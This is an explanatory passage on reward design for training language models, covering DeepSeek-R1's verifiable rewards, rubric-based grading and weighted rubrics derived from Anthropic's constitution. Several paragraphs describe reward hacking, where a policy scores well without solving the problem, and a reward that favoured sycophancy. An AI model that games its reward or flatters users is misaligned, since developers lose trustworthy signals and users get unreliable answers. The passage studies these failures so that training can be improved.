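*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example of training on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, on the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running code against test cases. The second was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

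Training used GRPO with 16 responses to each question. Suppose all 16 have the right format and four are correct. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

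During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek had skipped supervised fine-tuning, and the reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so the policy could develop its own way of reasoning. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that the policy finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the reward model to fix this would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. Both reasons follow from over-optimisation. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, compared with about 500 for InstructGPT, so its policy would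 have had far more time to exploit errors in a learned score.

Checks of this kind cannot measure the quality of a condolence letter, or even how clearly a mathematics solution is explained. R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-domain questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

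For general helpfulness, DeepSeek went back to a separate reward model with a single output, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the pairs instead of people. It judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in the average verdict. DeepSeek also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. It trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

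DeepSeek used these learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. R1 still needed a separate reward model, but not one trained directly on human rankings.

### Rubrics and principles

A rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading a response, can be used to check responses to tasks with no single right answer. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each training prompt in advance. A language model then gives each criterion 1 point if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and also scores the whole response out of 10. Short programs check exact requirements such as a word limit.

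Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third. Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. If its overall mark is 8 out of 10 and it passes one of two checks, the reward is the average of 0.67, 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.66.

The method uses no human comparisons and no trained reward model. Adding rubrics and checks raised the Qwen judge's score for following precise instructions from 61.8 to 71.0 on RewardBench 2. Training four policies with the reward raised their average scores across five benchmarks of instruction following, chat and writing by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are measured against the same policies before training, so they don't show that a scalar reward model would have done worse.

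Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one rubric for everything, based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The researchers used the 89 that varied most in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its grades:

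$$r(x, y) = \beta_1 g_1 + \beta_2 g_2 + \dots + \beta_{89} g_{89}$$

Each g is a grade and each β is its weight. The researchers estimated the weights by fitting the Plackett–Luce model to rankings of several responses to each prompt, so the mathematics is the same as for human rankings. This model's features are 89 readable grades, while an ordinary reward model uses the entries of a vector that nobody can interpret.

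The rankings came from the model that the researchers were about to fine-tune, not from people. The model read the full constitution and chose the response that fitted it best, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all. It also graded the responses on the criteria. The researchers did this with three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B), each with its own rankings and weights. They note that developers could estimate the weights from human preferences instead.

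The main attraction is that a developer can see what the reward favours and change it. The weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The flaw was confined to that one number, whereas an ordinary reward model would spread it over billions of parameters. When the researchers replaced the weight with a penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, even for kinds of text left out of training.

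A rubric can also keep a bias in the rankings from reaching the policy. The researchers altered more and more job recommendations in the preference data to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made increasingly stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric measures whether a response treats men and women differently, but has no criterion for which jobs suit men or women, so it could learn little of the stereotype.

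These results come from training with limited optimization. Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set for each prompt, so the training did not involve searching for new responses that exploit the grader. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning might lead to reward hacking, and that behaviour missing from the rubric could change in unwanted ways. Using one model as the ranker, the grader and the model being trained adds another risk, because any flaw it fails to recognise affects all three roles.

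A rubric also does not determine what people want. Raising the weight on helpfulness made responses more helpful but also more harmful. The method lets a developer adjust this trade-off but does not determine the right balance, so someone still has to choose it, either by setting the weights or by supplying rankings.

### What do laboratories rely on now?

Most documented training recipes combine several kinds of reward. Karpathy writes in his review of 2025 that labs added verifiable rewards to RLHF that year. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both learned from mixtures of reward signals.

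The evidence for 2026 is less specific. Weng and colleagues cite technical reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programmed checks are used in large-scale training. This shows that laboratories use the newer methods, but it doesn't show how much of the reward comes from each, or which companies have stopped collecting human rankings. Lambert still describes reward models as "core to the modern approach to RLHF".

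Developers have moved away from human rankings most on tasks with a checkable answer. Human rankings remain a natural source for tone, humour, creative writing and personal advice, where the goal is to measure what people prefer. Even there, an AI can supply the comparisons, as it did for the released model R1, at far lower cost than paying people to read 66,000 pairs. The savings are worthwhile only if the AI's verdicts match people's, which a developer can check only by having people compare some of the same responses.
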